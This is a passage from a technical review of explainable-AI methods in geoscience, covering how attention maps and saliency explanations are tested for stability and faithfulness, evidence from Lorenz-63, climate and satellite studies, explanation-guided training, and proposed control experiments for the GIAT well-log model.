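Even if attention weights did show what a model used, they wouldn't necessarily have to stay the same under small changes. Parts of the Earth system respond strongly to slight differences, and a correct explanation may have to change as sharply as the response. This is hard to check because researchers rarely know the correct explanation. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) chose a system simple enough that they could calculate it.

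### Explanations checked against known equations

The Lorenz-63 system is a simplified description of a fluid that circulates because of heat. Three numbers, x, y and z, describe its state, and three equations give the rate at which each number changes:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Plotted in three dimensions, the states form two lobes, like the wings of a butterfly. The system circles one lobe for a while and then crosses to the other. It is deterministic, but a tiny difference in the starting state can determine whether it crosses. This sensitivity varies with the state. Over 0.25 time units, the equations' growth rates imply that a small displacement grows by about 2% near the middle of a lobe but can grow more than fivefold near the crossing, for example at x = y = 0 and z = 15.

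Higgs and colleagues trained a small neural network to use the current state to predict the state 0.25 time units later. The network was almost perfectly accurate, with an R² of 0.9999 on test data. They then applied seven explanation methods to it and compared the results with references they had calculated from the equations alone.

The basic reference is the tangent-linear model, which weather forecasters use to trace how small changes spread. It starts with how each variable affects the rate of change of every variable. For example, raising y by 0.1 raises the rate of change of x by 1, so x is 0.01 higher after a step of 0.01 time units. Chaining 25 such steps gives a table of nine slopes, one for the effect of each starting value on each forecast value.

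Slopes are the right reference for methods that report sensitivity, but other methods report contributions, or how much of the output each input accounts for. Higgs and colleagues therefore built two more references from the same slopes. The state-weighted reference multiplies each slope by the variable's current value. The path-integrated reference averages each slope along a straight line from a chosen baseline state to the current state, then multiplies that average by the variable's change between the two states.

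Explanation methods can give very different answers even for a simple function such as f(y) = y². At y = 3, the slope is 6, the state-weighted value is 18, and the path-integrated value from a baseline of 0 is 9. Only the path-integrated value equals the rise in the output, from 0 to 9, but the slope is still the correct answer to a question about small changes.

The seven methods divided in the same way. With one exception, the sizes of their scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the reference that matched their definition, but only at 0.19 to 0.33 with a mismatched one. When the signs of the scores were included, the slope method had almost no correlation with the methods that weight slopes by the current state (−0.08 to 0.02). Two explanations of the same prediction can therefore both be correct even if they are almost uncorrelated.

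Attention maps are hard to test this way because an attention weight is neither a slope nor a contribution. Even if known equations connected well logs to rock types, it wouldn't be clear what reference a tester should derive from them for *GIAT*.

### Accurate forecasts with the wrong slopes

Higgs and colleagues also asked where in the system the explanations were closest to the physics. At 500 states, they measured how unevenly the equations stretch small displacements, as the ratio of the greatest stretching to the least. This ratio is high in the corridor between the lobes. For six of the seven methods, the mismatch with the appropriate reference fell as the ratio rose, with rank correlations between −0.46 and −0.80. The network's forecast errors rose with the ratio, but the correlation was much weaker, at 0.23. The explanations could thus depart most from the physics in the calm lobes,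 where the forecasts were best.

They attribute this to errors not growing quickly in a calm region, so a network can have many wrong slopes and still forecast well. In the corridor, a network with the wrong slopes would soon be far off. Some of the pattern may also come from the way they measured the mismatch, which compares the directions of two sets of slopes, so the same error can count for more when the slopes are small. If the true slopes for two inputs are 5 and 1 and the network's are 5 and 1.5, the mismatch is only 0.004. If the true slopes are 0.5 and 0.1 and the network's are 0.5 and 0.6, it is 0.22, although one slope is wrong by 0.5 in both cases.

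The method that reports slopes gives the network's own slopes exactly, so if they don't match the equations, the network learned the wrong ones. The explanation is then faithful to the model but wrong about the fluid. A geologist looking at an attention map also has to work out whether an error comes from the explanation or the model, but has no equations to help.

Higgs and colleagues did not measure how stable the explanations were. The explanations are probably steadier in the calm lobes, and if so, a noise test would give its best scores where the network had learned the least about the physics.

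### When an unstable explanation is right

Higgs and colleagues argue that robustness tests may not suit systems near tipping points or critical thresholds, where small changes cause large responses. An explanation that changes sharply there may be physically realistic rather than defective.

A one-variable version of the crossing between lobes illustrates the argument. Let the forecast be tanh(10x), which is close to −1 (one lobe) when x is well below zero and close to 1 (the other lobe) when x is well above it. At x = 0 the slope is 10, because a slight push decides the outcome. At x = 0.3 the outcome is nearly settled and the slope is 0.1. The slope is the correct explanation here, but it changes a hundredfold over a distance of 0.3, so it would score lower on a robustness test. Averaging the slope from −0.3 to 0.3 would improve the score but understate the slope at x = 0 by a factor of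 three.

I find this argument convincing within limits, but Higgs and colleagues do not test it, and it excuses an unstable explanation only where the system being modelled is sensitive. A badly trained network can also have slopes that change sharply, and nobody can distinguish the two cases from those changes alone. Sengupta and colleagues' theorem about outputs that jump has the same limitation, because it concerns the model's output and not whether the real system also jumps.

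Telling them apart requires an independent reference, which some weather models have. Higgs and colleagues review two comparisons between AI weather models and conventional models built from physical laws. For the cyclone Xynthia, both kinds of model traced the storm's strengthening to the same narrow band of moist air. In the other, the AI model GraphCast overestimated the effect of moisture by a factor of about ten and showed spurious sensitivity at the location of the change. Its slopes were numerically exact, so the fault was again in what the model had learned.

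Lorenz-63 is a best case for this kind of check, as Higgs and colleagues acknowledge. It has three variables and exact equations, while a weather model has millions of variables and only an approximate reference. No such reference exists for rock types.

### Stable explanations of climate maps

Without a reference, researchers have to score explanations by their general properties. *Finding the right XAI method* (Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) does this for two networks that predict the decade of a map of annual average temperatures. The maps came from 40 simulations of 1920 to 2080 with one climate model. The simulations had the same greenhouse gases and other outside influences but slightly different starting atmospheres, so they differed in weather but not in long-term warming. A plain multilayer network identified the right decade for 67% of test maps, and a convolutional network,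 which detects local patterns, did so for 71%.

Skill scores measure each explanation method against a map of random numbers. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than the random map. The scores below are for the plain network, except for the localisation limit, which covers both networks.

| Property | What the tests measure | Skill scores |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Whether the explanation stays similar when noise is added to the temperatures | 0.85 to 0.93 for all nine methods |
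| Faithfulness | Whether replacing the highlighted places changes the prediction | At most about 0.6; lower for gradient-type methods, and negative on one test |
| Randomisation | Whether the explanation changes when the network's weights do | 0.58 to 0.99, with gradient-type methods ahead |
| Complexity | Whether the explanation concentrates on a few places | At most 0.47 |
| Localisation | Whether it highlights a region chosen in advance, here the North Atlantic | At most 0.33 |

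The gradient-type methods are the plain gradient and three methods that average it over noisy copies of the input, the network or both. They were as robust as the other methods, most of which multiply the gradient by the input or do something similar, but they were less faithful. All nine methods had robustness scores above 0.8, including those with negative scores on a test of faithfulness. This is the most direct evidence from climate science that stability can fail to distinguish faithful explanations from unfaithful ones.

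The high robustness scores are also measured against a lenient baseline. Bommer and colleagues compared the explanations with a random map that they redrew every time they added noise, so the baseline changed completely. A score of 0.85 means that the real explanation changed about 15% as much as the random maps did.

The faithfulness result also needs careful interpretation. Suppose one place on the map has a slope of 2 and a temperature 3 units above average, and another has a slope of 5 and a temperature 0.1 units above average. If the output responds linearly, replacing the temperature with the average lowers the output by 6 at the first place and by 0.5 at the second. The gradient ranks the second place higher, while gradient times input ranks the first place higher, which agrees with the test. If the first place had been 3 units below average, replacing its temperature would have raised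 the output by 6 while the gradient stayed at 2, so a correct gradient can get a negative score. Bommer and colleagues acknowledge that gradients measure something different from what the test measures, and that they are bound to do worse on it.

Gradient-type methods also did best when the researchers disturbed the networks' weights, a test in which a faithful explanation should change. Calling these methods unfaithful would therefore be too simple, because they accurately describe how sensitive a network's output is to each input, even though they are poor at describing how much each input contributed to that output.

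Robustness did vary between methods in the convolutional network. The most robust was a composite form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the prediction back through the network layer by layer and divides it among the inputs. It was less faithful than simpler forms of the method, and Bommer and colleagues conclude that it gives up some faithfulness for a simpler and more robust explanation. Averaging over noisy inputs made the gradient more robust in the convolutional network but, contrary to earlier claims, made no significant difference in the plain network.

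### Where the tests themselves fail

Each of these scores is only as reliable as the test that produces it. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, examined ten such tests on networks that identify land cover in satellite images. The tests covered the same five properties. Most came from work on ordinary photographs, where a small object usually stands out from a background, whereas a forest or field can fill an entire satellite image.

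Redundant information in images undermines tests of faithfulness that remove pixels. In one image, a network gave "agricultural land" a probability of 0.90. When Klotz and colleagues covered part of the fields with a black rectangle, the probability rose to 0.99. The remaining fields were enough to identify the land cover, and a black rectangle is unlike anything in the training images. In another case, they removed the half of the pixels that an explanation ranked highest, and the probability was still 0.64. The explanation could have been faithful and still scored badly, because the remaining pixels carried the same information.

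Tests of localisation and complexity have related problems. If one type of land covers the whole image, every possible explanation highlights the correct region and gets the maximum localisation score. For an image of a forest, an explanation that highlighted all the trees evenly scored 0.08 for concentration, while one that highlighted a small patch scored 0.47, even though the trees elsewhere were just as informative.

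Klotz and colleagues then assessed the reliability of the tests themselves. A reliable test should give similar scores after a minor disturbance to the images or the network, and different scores after a disturbance that changes the prediction. On a scale where 1 is ideal, the two robustness tests scored 0.79 and 0.68, the faithfulness tests 0.60 and 0.56, and the localisation tests 0.52 and 0.51. They therefore recommend robustness tests, along with tests that randomise the model.

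But their own results give a reason for caution. They included a map of random numbers among the explanations, and it scored higher than every real method for average sensitivity on two of the three sets of images. Average sensitivity measures the typical change under noise, and higher scores are better here.

| Images | Random map | Best real method |
|---|---|---|
| BigEarthNet (Europe) | 0.85 | 0.88 |
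| DeepGlobe (South and South-East Asia) | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Five Billion Pixels (China) | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The other robustness test measures the largest change instead of the average, and the random map did worse on it than the best real method on all three sets. Klotz and colleagues explain that a large set of uniformly drawn numbers stays fairly similar on average from one draw to the next. They also warn that a reliable test is not necessarily valid.

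Bommer and colleagues also used average sensitivity, but found the random map far less stable than the real explanations. The same test therefore ranked random numbers near the bottom in their study and at the top in the other. The difference probably comes from details such as how the researchers scaled the maps before comparing them. GIAT's PCC and SSIM are different measures, but they can also depend on scaling and on the choice of noise. To tell whether a stability score is good, a reader needs to compare it with the scores of at least a random map and a constant map.

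### Thick beds, thin beds and boundaries

None of these studies tested attention or involved rock types, so applying their findings to well logs is an inference. The numbers in the examples below are invented.

The tipping-point argument doesn't apply directly to rock layers, because a detector miscounting a few gamma rays doesn't change the rock. Rock can change completely within a foot, but an attention map shows that change as a difference between the rows for two depths. A noise test compares the same row before and after noise is added, so abrupt geology doesn't by itself justify a row that changes under noise.

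In the middle of a thick, uniform bed, there is little reason for an explanation to be unstable. Every reading for several metres around indicates the same rock, and noise within the tool's error doesn't change that. If such noise makes the attention map jump from this bed to a different one, the map is probably unfaithful, or else the model is using evidence it shouldn't need.

Even here, a depth-by-depth comparison can mislead. Suppose a model attends to four depths in one sandstone bed with weights of 0.26, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.24, and noise changes them to 0.24, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.26. The PCC between the two rows is −1, the lowest possible score, but all the attention is still on the same bed and nothing of geological interest has changed. The four depths are interchangeable, like the fields in the satellite image. Higgs and colleagues suggest that tests of faithfulness should change physically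 connected groups of inputs together, and the same idea would help with tests of stability. Adding up the weights within each bed before comparing maps would show no change in this example.

A boundary between two rocks is different, because the tool mixes readings from both sides. Suppose clean sandstone at 30 API units lies on shale at 100, and the gamma-ray tool reads 65 at the contact. For the commercial tool described earlier, running at 20 feet per minute, the random error at that level is about 7 units, so one pass might give 58 and the next 72. If the model labels the rock by whether the reading is above or below 65, the label changes between passes, and a faithful map may have to move from the sandstone above to the shale below. The engineer still can't use either map to choose what to check. But the disagreement between the maps shows that the label was borderline, and a bias matrix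 that kept both maps on the sandstone would hide this.

Stable explanations could do the most harm where beds are thin. A layer of shale one foot thick can block the flow of gas between two sandstones, so a geologist would want to know about it. If the tool averages over two feet, the shale raises the gamma-ray reading from 30 to 65, a bump about five times the random error. A faithful attention map should change when a tester removes that bump. Adding enough noise to hide the bump would not be a fair test of stability, because it would remove real evidence.

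A model's design can also make it miss the bed. If a filter averages 25 readings taken every half-foot, a one-foot shale raises its average from 30 to only about 36. In a bias matrix built from such filters, the thin shale would look like more of the surrounding sandstone. The map would be very steady there because the model had smoothed away the one feature that mattered. Shorter filters would preserve more of the bed but let through more noise.

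A single stability score for a whole well averages over all these settings. Suppose 80% of the depths are inside thick beds, where a model's maps have a PCC of 0.95 under noise, and 20% are at boundaries and thin beds, where the PCC is 0.50. The average is 0.86, close to GIAT's 0.85 in Kansas. This model's maps would be steady where the rock is uniform and would change where the label is in doubt, which might be exactly right. A model with a PCC of 0.86 everywhere would have the same average, but its maps would be less steady than they should be in the thick beds and perhaps too steady at the boundaries.

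## Whether steadier attention improves accuracy or only appearance

GIAT is both the steadiest and the most accurate model in its own paper, but the other models there don't follow the same pattern. In the paper's Kansas results, DRSN-GAF had the second-highest accuracy, 90.8%, but the least stable maps, with a PCC of 0.39. ReFormer, a modified transformer, had a PCC of 0.71 but an accuracy of only 86.2%. The models ranked in the same order in the Daqing results. DRSN-GAF isn't a transformer, so its maps may not be comparable with attention maps. Still, a model can evidently identify rocks well while its maps change a lot, so developers can't assume that steadying a model's maps will also make it more accurate.

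### Penalties, prior knowledge and expert masks

"Regularisation" covers several ways of steadying or steering explanations. SEAT, for example, adds penalties for instability to the training loss. Such penalties could raise accuracy if the explanation was unstable because the model relied on noise, since the model might then learn to ignore the noise. But they could also push the explanation towards a constant one, as Subhash and colleagues warned. With SEAT's penalties, F1 scores barely changed.

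GIAT builds prior knowledge into the attention step instead. When only a few wells are labelled, a model that already links similar rocks has less to learn and may pick up fewer coincidental patterns. The bias matrix, M, changes the attention weights the model uses, as well as the map that displays them. But if a label depended mainly on the readings that bypass attention, M could change the map with almost no effect on the label. GIAT's accuracy falls sharply without M, so this is unlikely to be the full explanation.

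A developer can also train an explanation to match a mask, which is an expert's marking of the part of the input that justifies the label. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, give the usual form of the loss:

L_pred(f(X), Y) + λ L_exp(ξ(f, X, Y), Ẽ)

The first term penalises wrong predictions by the model f. The second, weighted by λ, penalises disagreement between the explanation ξ and the mask Ẽ. That penalty could raise accuracy by drawing the model away from a shortcut, but a model can also bring its explanation into agreement with the mask without changing the evidence it uses to make predictions.

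For example, suppose an attention step gives a caved-in shale a weight of 0.8 and a clean sandstone a weight of 0.2. Their values are 1 and 0.5, so they contribute 0.8 and 0.1 to the output. A geologist's mask marks only the sandstone as relevant. Training could cut the shale's weight to 0.1 and raise its value to 8, while raising the sandstone's weight to 0.9 and cutting its value to 0.11. The contributions would still be 0.8 and about 0.1. The attention map would then highlight the sandstone, as the geologist wanted, but the prediction would be almost the same.

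### A test with planted shortcuts

Dembinsky and colleagues tested how much guided training changes a model and how much it changes only the explanation. They pasted pictures of clothing at random positions onto photographs, and the models had to name the item of clothing. The training images also contained a shortcut to the answer: a coloured square in the upper-left corner, the category of the background photograph, or a tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the clothing in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. In the main test it was random, so a model that relied on it would do badly.

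They used two models, a convolutional network (ResNet18) and a vision transformer, and tried four training objectives that Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, had combined:

- Sufficiency trains the model to name the clothing when an average colour replaces the background.
- Uncertainty trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all ten classes when a patch covers the clothing.
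- Invariance penalises any importance that the explanation gives to pixels outside the clothing.
- Alignment rewards similarity between the explanation and the outline of the clothing.

Sufficiency and Uncertainty change the images the model learns from. Invariance and Alignment act on the explanation, which in this experiment was the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel.

Constraining the explanation raised plausibility, measured as the share of importance that fell on the clothing, by up to 14 percentage points on average, but it raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Sufficiency raised plausibility less but raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average. These accuracy gains may be slightly overstated, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each objective by its accuracy on the images with random shortcuts.

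The plausibility gains carried over to other gradient-based explanations, but they were weaker and less consistent for methods that hide parts of the image and measure how the output changes. If the models had fully shifted to relying on the clothing, these methods should have shown that hiding it affected the output more. So training probably changed the gradients more than it changed what the models relied on.

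Dembinsky and colleagues support this with a more direct check, comparing the models' accuracy on images that contained only the clothing with their accuracy on images that contained only the shortcut. Sufficiency shifted ResNet18 towards the clothing most reliably when the shortcut was a square or a background. It worked less well against the tint, which no mask can remove because it also covers the clothing. Well logs could contain both kinds of shortcut. A geologist could mask a caved-in shale twelve metres away, but not a calibration error that shifts the density curve along the whole well.

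Guidance brought no noteworthy gain when the training images contained no shortcut, and it often reduced accuracy on test images where the shortcut still worked. A model that had learned the shortcut might therefore score higher on a blind well drilled by the same crew in the same field, and a developer who tested only on that well could reject the better model.

### How accuracy can rise while fidelity falls

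Dembinsky and colleagues found that neither kind of objective reliably improved faithfulness, which they call fidelity. Accuracy and fidelity diverged most clearly when the background matched the clothing in 95% of training images. In that case, the sufficiency objective raised ResNet18's accuracy on the images with random backgrounds and made it rely more on the clothing, but fidelity fell for all six explanation methods they tested.

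Their fidelity score comes from replacing pixels in two orders, most important first and least important first. After each of n steps, the tester checks whether the model still gives its original label:

Σ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) × ((n − i + 1)/n)³

Mᵢ is 1 if the label has stayed the same through step i when the most important pixels are removed first, and 0 if it hasn't. Lᵢ is the same measure with the least important pixels removed first. The cubed fraction gives the early steps the most weight. With four steps, its values are 1, 0.42, 0.13 and 0.02.

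Suppose a model relies only on the background, and its explanation correctly ranks the background first. The label changes at the first step when the most important pixels are removed first, and only at the fourth step in the opposite order. The score is 1 + 0.42 + 0.13 = 1.55. If training then teaches the model to recognise the clothing as well, the explanation might rank the pixels as before, but the label no longer changes at the first step because the clothing still supports it. The score drops to 0.55, although the model has become harder to mislead.

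Something like this may have happened in the experiment. Dembinsky and colleagues measured fidelity on images where the background still usually matched the clothing, so a model that had learned to use both had a spare source of evidence. Sufficiency had also trained the model on images in which an average colour replaced pixels, as in the main fidelity test. That training can't be the whole explanation, since a version of the test that added noise instead led to similar conclusions.

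They observed another way for fidelity to fall when they combined all four objectives against the coloured square. Accuracy, reliance on the clothing and plausibility all improved, but training seems to have moved the explanation towards the clothing further than it moved the model. The explanation could be faithful before training because it pointed to the square, but afterwards it looked better and described the model less accurately. Fidelity can therefore fall because the model has more evidence to draw on or because the explanation has changed more than the model has. To tell which, a tester has to remove the shortcut itself and see how the model responds.

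### The strongest results for steadier explanations

In *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the best recent case for training with explanations. They accept the critics' point that steadying an unfaithful map may leave the model's reasoning unchanged, so they start from an explanation derived from the model's behaviour. A search divides an image into regions and adds them one at a time, choosing each by its effect on the output, until the model gives its predicted class a probability of at least 0.7. They then transform the image, for instance by flipping it, and train the model so that the same search would select the corresponding regions in the same order.

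The results below are for a vision transformer on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. Stability is the overlap between the regions highlighted in an image and in its mirror image, with a penalty for very large regions. Insertion measures how quickly the model recognises the object as the highlighted regions appear, and deletion measures how much support for the object remains as they disappear.

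| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.6% | 93.3% |
| Stability (higher is better) | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.14 | 0.05 |

Two older methods, which train for consistent gradient-based maps, left stability at 0.14 and 0.13 on the same test and cut accuracy by 1.7 and 1.0 points. Penalising inconsistent maps can thus fail to make the underlying evidence more consistent.

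On the full ImageNet set, the new method raised accuracy from 81.4% to 82.6%, but ordinary extra training reached 82.2%. The gain was much clearer on ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual poses and settings. Accuracy there rose from 36.1% to 36.6% with ordinary extra training and to 40.9% with the new method. Matching the order of the regions as well as the final selection also raised accuracy on images with added noise from 45.5% to 53.1%, but hardly changed accuracy on clean images. These gains make it hard to argue that explanation training only improves appearance.

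The evidence about the explanations themselves is weaker. Jiao and colleagues measured stability, insertion and deletion with the same search they used in training. A separate, gradient-based method pointed to the object in 86.6% of images before training and 86.4% after. Their training also makes the model recognise objects from a few regions, much as Sufficiety does, so training on partial images may account for some of the accuracy gain. They don't report a version trained on randomly chosen regions, which would help separate the two effects.

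Chen, Guo and colleagues took a different approach in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022). They designed R2ET to keep the same features at the top of an explanation by adding two terms to the training loss. One rewards a wide gap in importance between the top k features and the rest, so that a small change is less likely to swap them, and the other penalises curvature. A later version of the paper appeared in 2024 as *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*.

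Chen and colleagues attacked the explanations with small changes designed to push features out of the top k. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, an ordinary model kept 59% of its top 50 features and R2ET kept 86%. On ADHD, a set of brain networks, the figures were 46% and 72%. Comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness, also improved on ADHD, from 0.05 with the ordinary model to 0.12 with R2ET. But on Bank, a table of customer data, R2ET kept 80% of the top eight features, while the ordinary model kept 83%.

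Chen and colleagues found that R2ET retains accuracy, but they considered only models that scored close to the ordinary model on validation data. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Even so, the AUC on ADHD fell from 0.77 to 0.72 in the test where R2ET's explanations were most stable. When Jiao and colleagues applied R2ET to their vision transformer, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 81.4% to 77.2%, though they were testing a competitor's method and may not have tuned it as well as its designers would have. R2ET shows that explanations can be stable with little loss of accuracy on small tasks, but it gives little reason to expect accuracy to rise.

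### When random guidance works as well

If expert guidance helps because it directs a model to the right evidence, wrong guidance should help less. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) tested this on models that answer questions about images. Such models often answer from the question alone. If most bananas in the training images are yellow, a model can answer "yellow" without using the picture. The test set had a different mix of answers, so this shortcut led to errors.

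Two methods, HINT and SCR, train models to respond to the regions that people consider relevant. Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with random regions and with irrelevant ones, which they obtained by reversing the human scores.

| Guidance | HINT, accuracy | SCR, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Regions people marked as relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0% | 49.2% |
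| Random regions | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random regions, redrawn in every round of training | 48.1% | 49.2% |

All the guidance worked equally well. The researchers concluded that it helped by interfering with training, so that the models partly lost what they had learned about which answers were common. Accuracy on the training set fell from 84% to between 70% and 76%. On another dataset, where the common answers stayed the same, guidance lowered test accuracy by about three to five points. Models trained with a penalty that used no marked regions, and only pushed them towards rejecting every answer, reached 48.9% on the original test.

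Models given human guidance responded better to relevant regions than models given irrelevant or random guidance, but even with HINT, only 30% of correct answers met Shrestha and colleagues' standard for relying on the right regions. Choosing the correct regions therefore improved the explanations slightly but made no difference to accuracy.

Other experiments found that the content of the guidance matters. In *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2021), training BERT's attention to match human explanations raised accuracy by 0.4% on a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another, and by 1.6% on a harder one. Randomised guidance did worse than no guidance. Ying and colleagues found that their combined method improved accuracy only with real human markings. Plausible explanations accompanied accurate predictions only when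 they were also faithful. Ying and colleagues had tried supervising attention weights directly, but dropped this after early experiments suggested it was ineffective.

Poor markings can also hide the value of good guidance. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) reports that one common method for finding the relevant objects in an image marked 5.4 objects per question, when only about 2.6 were relevant. If more than half of the markings are wrong, random guidance may look nearly as good as guidance based on them. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, found that matching human markings as closely as possible was not necessarily the best way to improve accuracy. Rock labels, whose depths are uncertain, have similar problems.

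The closest parallel to GIAT comes from biology, where some neural networks have connections that follow known pathways (groups of genes that work together). In *Sparsity is All You Need*, Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025) compared 15 such models with versions that replaced the pathways with random groupings but left out the same proportion of connections. The random versions did as well in 12 cases and better in three. They also seemed just as easy to interpret. In one model, the 100 highest-ranked features included 21 known tumour-related features with the real pathways and 20 with the random groupings.

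These networks resemble GIAT because they build prior knowledge into the model's structure rather than using it to penalize the model's explanation. A researcher who saw only the version with real pathways could easily have credited the biology for the model's accuracy and its sensible list of genes. GIAT's gains of more than ten points are also much larger than the 0.4% to 3% that *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) cites for earlier work that guided attention with human markings. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the size of GIAT's gains is a good reason to look for other sources of improvement.

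### Proposed controls for GIAT

Li, Yang and Li could test what M contributes by changing its content and keeping the rest of GIAT the same. An outside team would have to guess how the similarity matrix, S, becomes M, because the paper doesn't specify that step. The experiments below are only proposals.

One control would be to shuffle the rock labels before GIAT learns its filters. The transformer would still train on the correct labels, so only M would lose the information about which rock is which. Shuffling whole beds would be best, since shuffling individual depths would also destroy the thickness of the beds, and the filters might fail for that reason alone.

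Comparing M with a random matrix would test whether M has to match the well at all. The random matrix should be as smooth as M and have equally large values, because a weak or jagged one would make the comparison unfair. An easy way to make one is to compute M as usual and then shift it along the well by, say, 40 depths, wrapping round at the bottom. This would keep every value and every bright square, but the squares would no longer line up with the beds. In the noise test, the tester should compute M from the noisy logs before shifting it, so that noise affects the shifted matrix as much as the real one.

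The last control would drop M and give the filter responses to a plain transformer as ordinary inputs, alongside the five logs. With one filter for each of the three rock classes on each curve, that would add 15 numbers at every depth. The transformer would then have the same information as GIAT but would have to learn which depths to link. The table shows what the Kansas accuracy would mean in each case.

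| Proposed control | Accuracy stays near 94.7% | Accuracy falls to about 83.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Filters from shuffled labels | The filters' knowledge of rock types doesn't explain the gain | The gain depends on what the filters learned from the labels |
| M moved along the well | A bias of this size and smoothness helps even when it doesn't match the beds | M helps only when it matches the beds |
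| Filter responses as inputs | The extra information explains the gain, without any steering of attention | The gain depends on using the responses to steer attention |

The results could well fall in between. If GIAT scored 92% with shuffled labels, about three-quarters of its gain would remain without any information about rock types. If GIAT kept its accuracy with the moved matrix, this might be because the matrix still gives more weight to nearby depths, in which case a simple bias towards neighbouring depths might work just as well.

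The noise test should accompany each control. If moving M cut accuracy to 84% but left the PCC at 0.85, the maps would be as stable as GIAT's are now, but their bright squares would be over the wrong beds. The PCC then couldn't be evidence that a map reflects the geology. If the PCC also fell, Li, Yang and Li would have a much better argument that geological knowledge steadies the attention.

Each control would need several runs, because a single shuffle might do unusually well by chance. Caranzano and colleagues ran every model 20 times and tried 30 different randomisations on the five that were quick enough to train. Li, Yang and Li have so few wells that they should also hold out each one in turn. Shrestha and colleagues recommend publishing training accuracy alongside test accuracy, which would help here too. If M works mainly by stopping the transformer from memorising its training wells,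 accuracy on those wells should fall as accuracy on the blind well rises, but both could rise if M supplies information that the transformer lacked.

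## What geoscientists would need to judge an explanation reliable

Few geoscience papers use explanation methods. Jesper Dramsch, a machine-learning specialist at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), and several collaborators examined why in *Explainability can foster trust in artificial intelligence in geoscience* (2025). According to ECMWF's *Unlocking the black box*, they found that 25.5% of research papers mentioned AI but only 6.1% mentioned explainable AI. Many geoscientists saw the value of explanations but lacked the time and resources to produce them. Those working in surveying and natural hazards prioritized explanations only when a paying user or a funder required them.

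A client may require an explanation without requiring a test of it. *The Transparency Revolution in Geohazard Science* (Tosan, Nourani and colleagues, 2026) reviews 87 studies that applied explainable AI to landslides, floods and other hazards. The most common method was SHAP, which divides a prediction among the model's inputs. The review lists the stability of explanations among the field's unresolved problems.

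The law could also require explanations, depending on how a company uses a model. Higgs and colleagues note that the EU AI Act imposes transparency duties on high-risk AI systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of gas, water and electricity, but not the interpretation of well logs. A model that suggests rock types for a geologist to review would therefore probably fall outside those duties, but one that formed part of a gas network's safety system might be covered. Where the duties apply, developers must give users enough information to interpret the output, but the Act doesn't require an attention map or set a test of faithfulness. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the duties, so a company would need to check which dates now apply. The EU's data protection law has little bearing on geological interpretation because its rights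 over automated decisions cover decisions about people.

### What weather forecasters ask for

The most detailed evidence about users comes from weather forecasting. For *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 forecasters from the US National Weather Service. Each looked at one of two experimental AI products, one predicting the type of storm and the other the chance of severe hail. Before the interview, the forecasters rated 20 kinds of information as essential, useful or unnecessary, both for learning to use a new product and for forecasting with it.

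At least half the forecasters called seven of these items essential in both situations. They wanted to compare the product with observations, look up the input values behind an output, and interact with the product. They also wanted to know its inputs, track record, failure modes and performance against other products. The item closest to an attention map was knowing which information the model treated as most important, for example from a heatmap. Cains and colleagues don't include it among the items they describe as essential to at least half the forecasters. But all the forecasters rated knowing why a product works or fails as essential or useful during training.

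In the interviews, 14 of the 16 forecasters had more trust when given information about how past predictions had compared with the actual weather. Plausibility also mattered to forecasters who gave the product a medium or high rating at first sight. Before seeing any evidence of its accuracy, they said it matched how they expected storms to behave.

Wirz, Demuth and colleagues (2024), in *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use*, added 13 interviews about coastal fog. Some forecasters cared little about how developers built a product, as long as it verified well and helped them do their job. *An Assessment of How Domain Experts Evaluate Machine Learning in Operational Meteorology* describes a survey at a 2021 forecasting experiment. Participants judged machine-learning products much as they judged other products, but forecasters, researchers and academics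 disagreed about which factors make a new product succeed.

These studies recorded what people wanted and trusted, but not whether an explanation helped them catch a wrong forecast. Forecasters find out within a day or two whether the hail fell, while a geologist may never see a core from the interval in question, so misplaced trust in a model takes much longer to correct. Good explanations could therefore be more useful in well logging than in forecasting, but bad ones could also go unnoticed for longer.

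Users also differ in what they need. Higgs and colleagues point out that a method can be mathematically valid but only partly relevant to a particular group. A developer looking for shortcuts in a rock-type model needs to know how it treats damaged intervals in many wells, while the engineer planning cement needs to know which bed to recheck in one well. An average of the model's attention across a field might help the developer, but it would give the engineer no information about the feldspar-rich sandstone.

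### How far experts disagree

Geologists' expectations vary widely, which matters because they naturally judge a model's attention map by whether it highlights what they expect. In *What do you think this is?*, Bond, Gibbs and colleagues (2007) collected 412 interpretations of one seismic section, an image of underground layers made from reflected sound waves. They had generated the section from a geological model, so they knew the answer. It showed inversion, in which a fault forms as the crust stretches and later moves the other way under compression. Only 21% of participants recognised this. The most common answer, at 26%, was compression alone.

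Students and people with more than 15 years' experience were equally likely to be wrong (76% in both groups). Two of the experienced participants marked the same two features as faults, though neither was a fault in the original model. Each drew the type of fault they specialised in, compressional for one and extensional for the other.

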